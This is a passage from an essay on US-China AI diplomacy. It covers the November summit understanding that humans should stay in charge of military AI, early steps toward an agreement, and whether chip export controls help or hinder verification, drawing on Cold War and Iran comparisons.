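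Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). More than a week later, neither side had explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Trump also said at the summit that he opposed global AI regulation, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

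The two countries have parts of the draft agreement's first two stages in place. They have a statement by their leaders and the beginnings of an incident channel, but they have not exchanged data centre locations, given each other advance notice of training runs or jointly tested chip monitoring. Their position is a little like that of the United States and the Soviet Union in the summer of 1963, when they had agreed on a hotline but had no inspectors.

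Wider international bodies have made no more progress. The United Nations created a scientific panel on AI and a dialogue between governments in 2025, but neither can impose limits. The international network of AI safety institutes shares testing methods, but China isn't a member. China has proposed its own global AI organisation, based in Shanghai. Asia Times (2026) reported that in July China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the global South. Two groups of countries with different rules could make a single agreement harder to reach, although each group would give its leading power some influence over countries that might otherwise stay out.

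### Do export controls buy time or destroy trust?

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. People who want an agreement disagree about whether this helps.

Supporters can point to Chinese developers' own complaints, such as the 2024 statement by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than money. Bessent thinks that China's chipmakers are probably many years behind. Anthropic argues in a policy paper that smuggling and distillation have let Chinese developers follow closely, and that closing these loopholes could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It expects that such a lead would also help efforts to discuss safety with Chinese experts.

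The Cold War also counts against the idea that export controls make agreement impossible. Western countries restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom from about 1950 to 1994, and every agreement in the table above dates from that period. More recently, the Commerce Department tightened its chip rules on 16 November, including for overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. The two presidents still reached their understanding on military AI three days later.

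Critics also have good evidence. When the United States extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies in September 2025, China announced sweeping controls on rare earths within two weeks, and the two countries suspended both measures only after their presidents met. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports analysts' view that the latest chip rules will test the current truce. Bauschard warns that a large American lead could make Beijing think it is running out of time to act, and cites a 2025 report that raised the possibility that China would act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI before the lead became permanent.

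The Cold War comparison is also imperfect because CoCom's export controls covered a wide range of goods, while the arms treaties mostly limited missiles and tests. With AI, inspectors would need to count the same chips that Washington restricts. If Beijing declared all its data centres, it would show American officials which chips had been smuggled and which Chinese factories to target next. Negotiators could offer an amnesty for declared chips, but Beijing would have to trust Washington to honour it.

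Controls may also weaken verification in the long run if they lead China to build a separate chip supply chain, because outsiders would find those chips harder to track. Bessent said China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it can buy with a licence, because it was trying to build its own supply. Chinese commentators told Asia Times that more restrictions would push companies towards self-sufficiency.

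The evidence so far suggests that controls are compatible with shallow agreements, such as hotlines and statements of principle. Nobody knows whether they are compatible with inspections, because neither government has offered any. Controls probably help if an agreement comes within the few years in which they slow China down. If it takes fifteen years, China may have the chips anyway and resent having been denied them.

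Washington could also offer to relax the controls in return for inspections. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and intrusive inspections in return for relief from sanctions, so economic pressure can lead to verification. But the United States left that deal in 2018, even though inspectors had reported that Iran was complying. American chip policy has been changeable too. In January 2026 Washington was moving to allow H200 sales, which Amodei called "crazy" (Bloomberg, *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’*, 2026), but by November it was tightening the rules. Chinese negotiators might reasonably doubt that any promise of access would last. And if China is already declining to buy the H200, it won't accept many inspections in return for an offer to sell it more.
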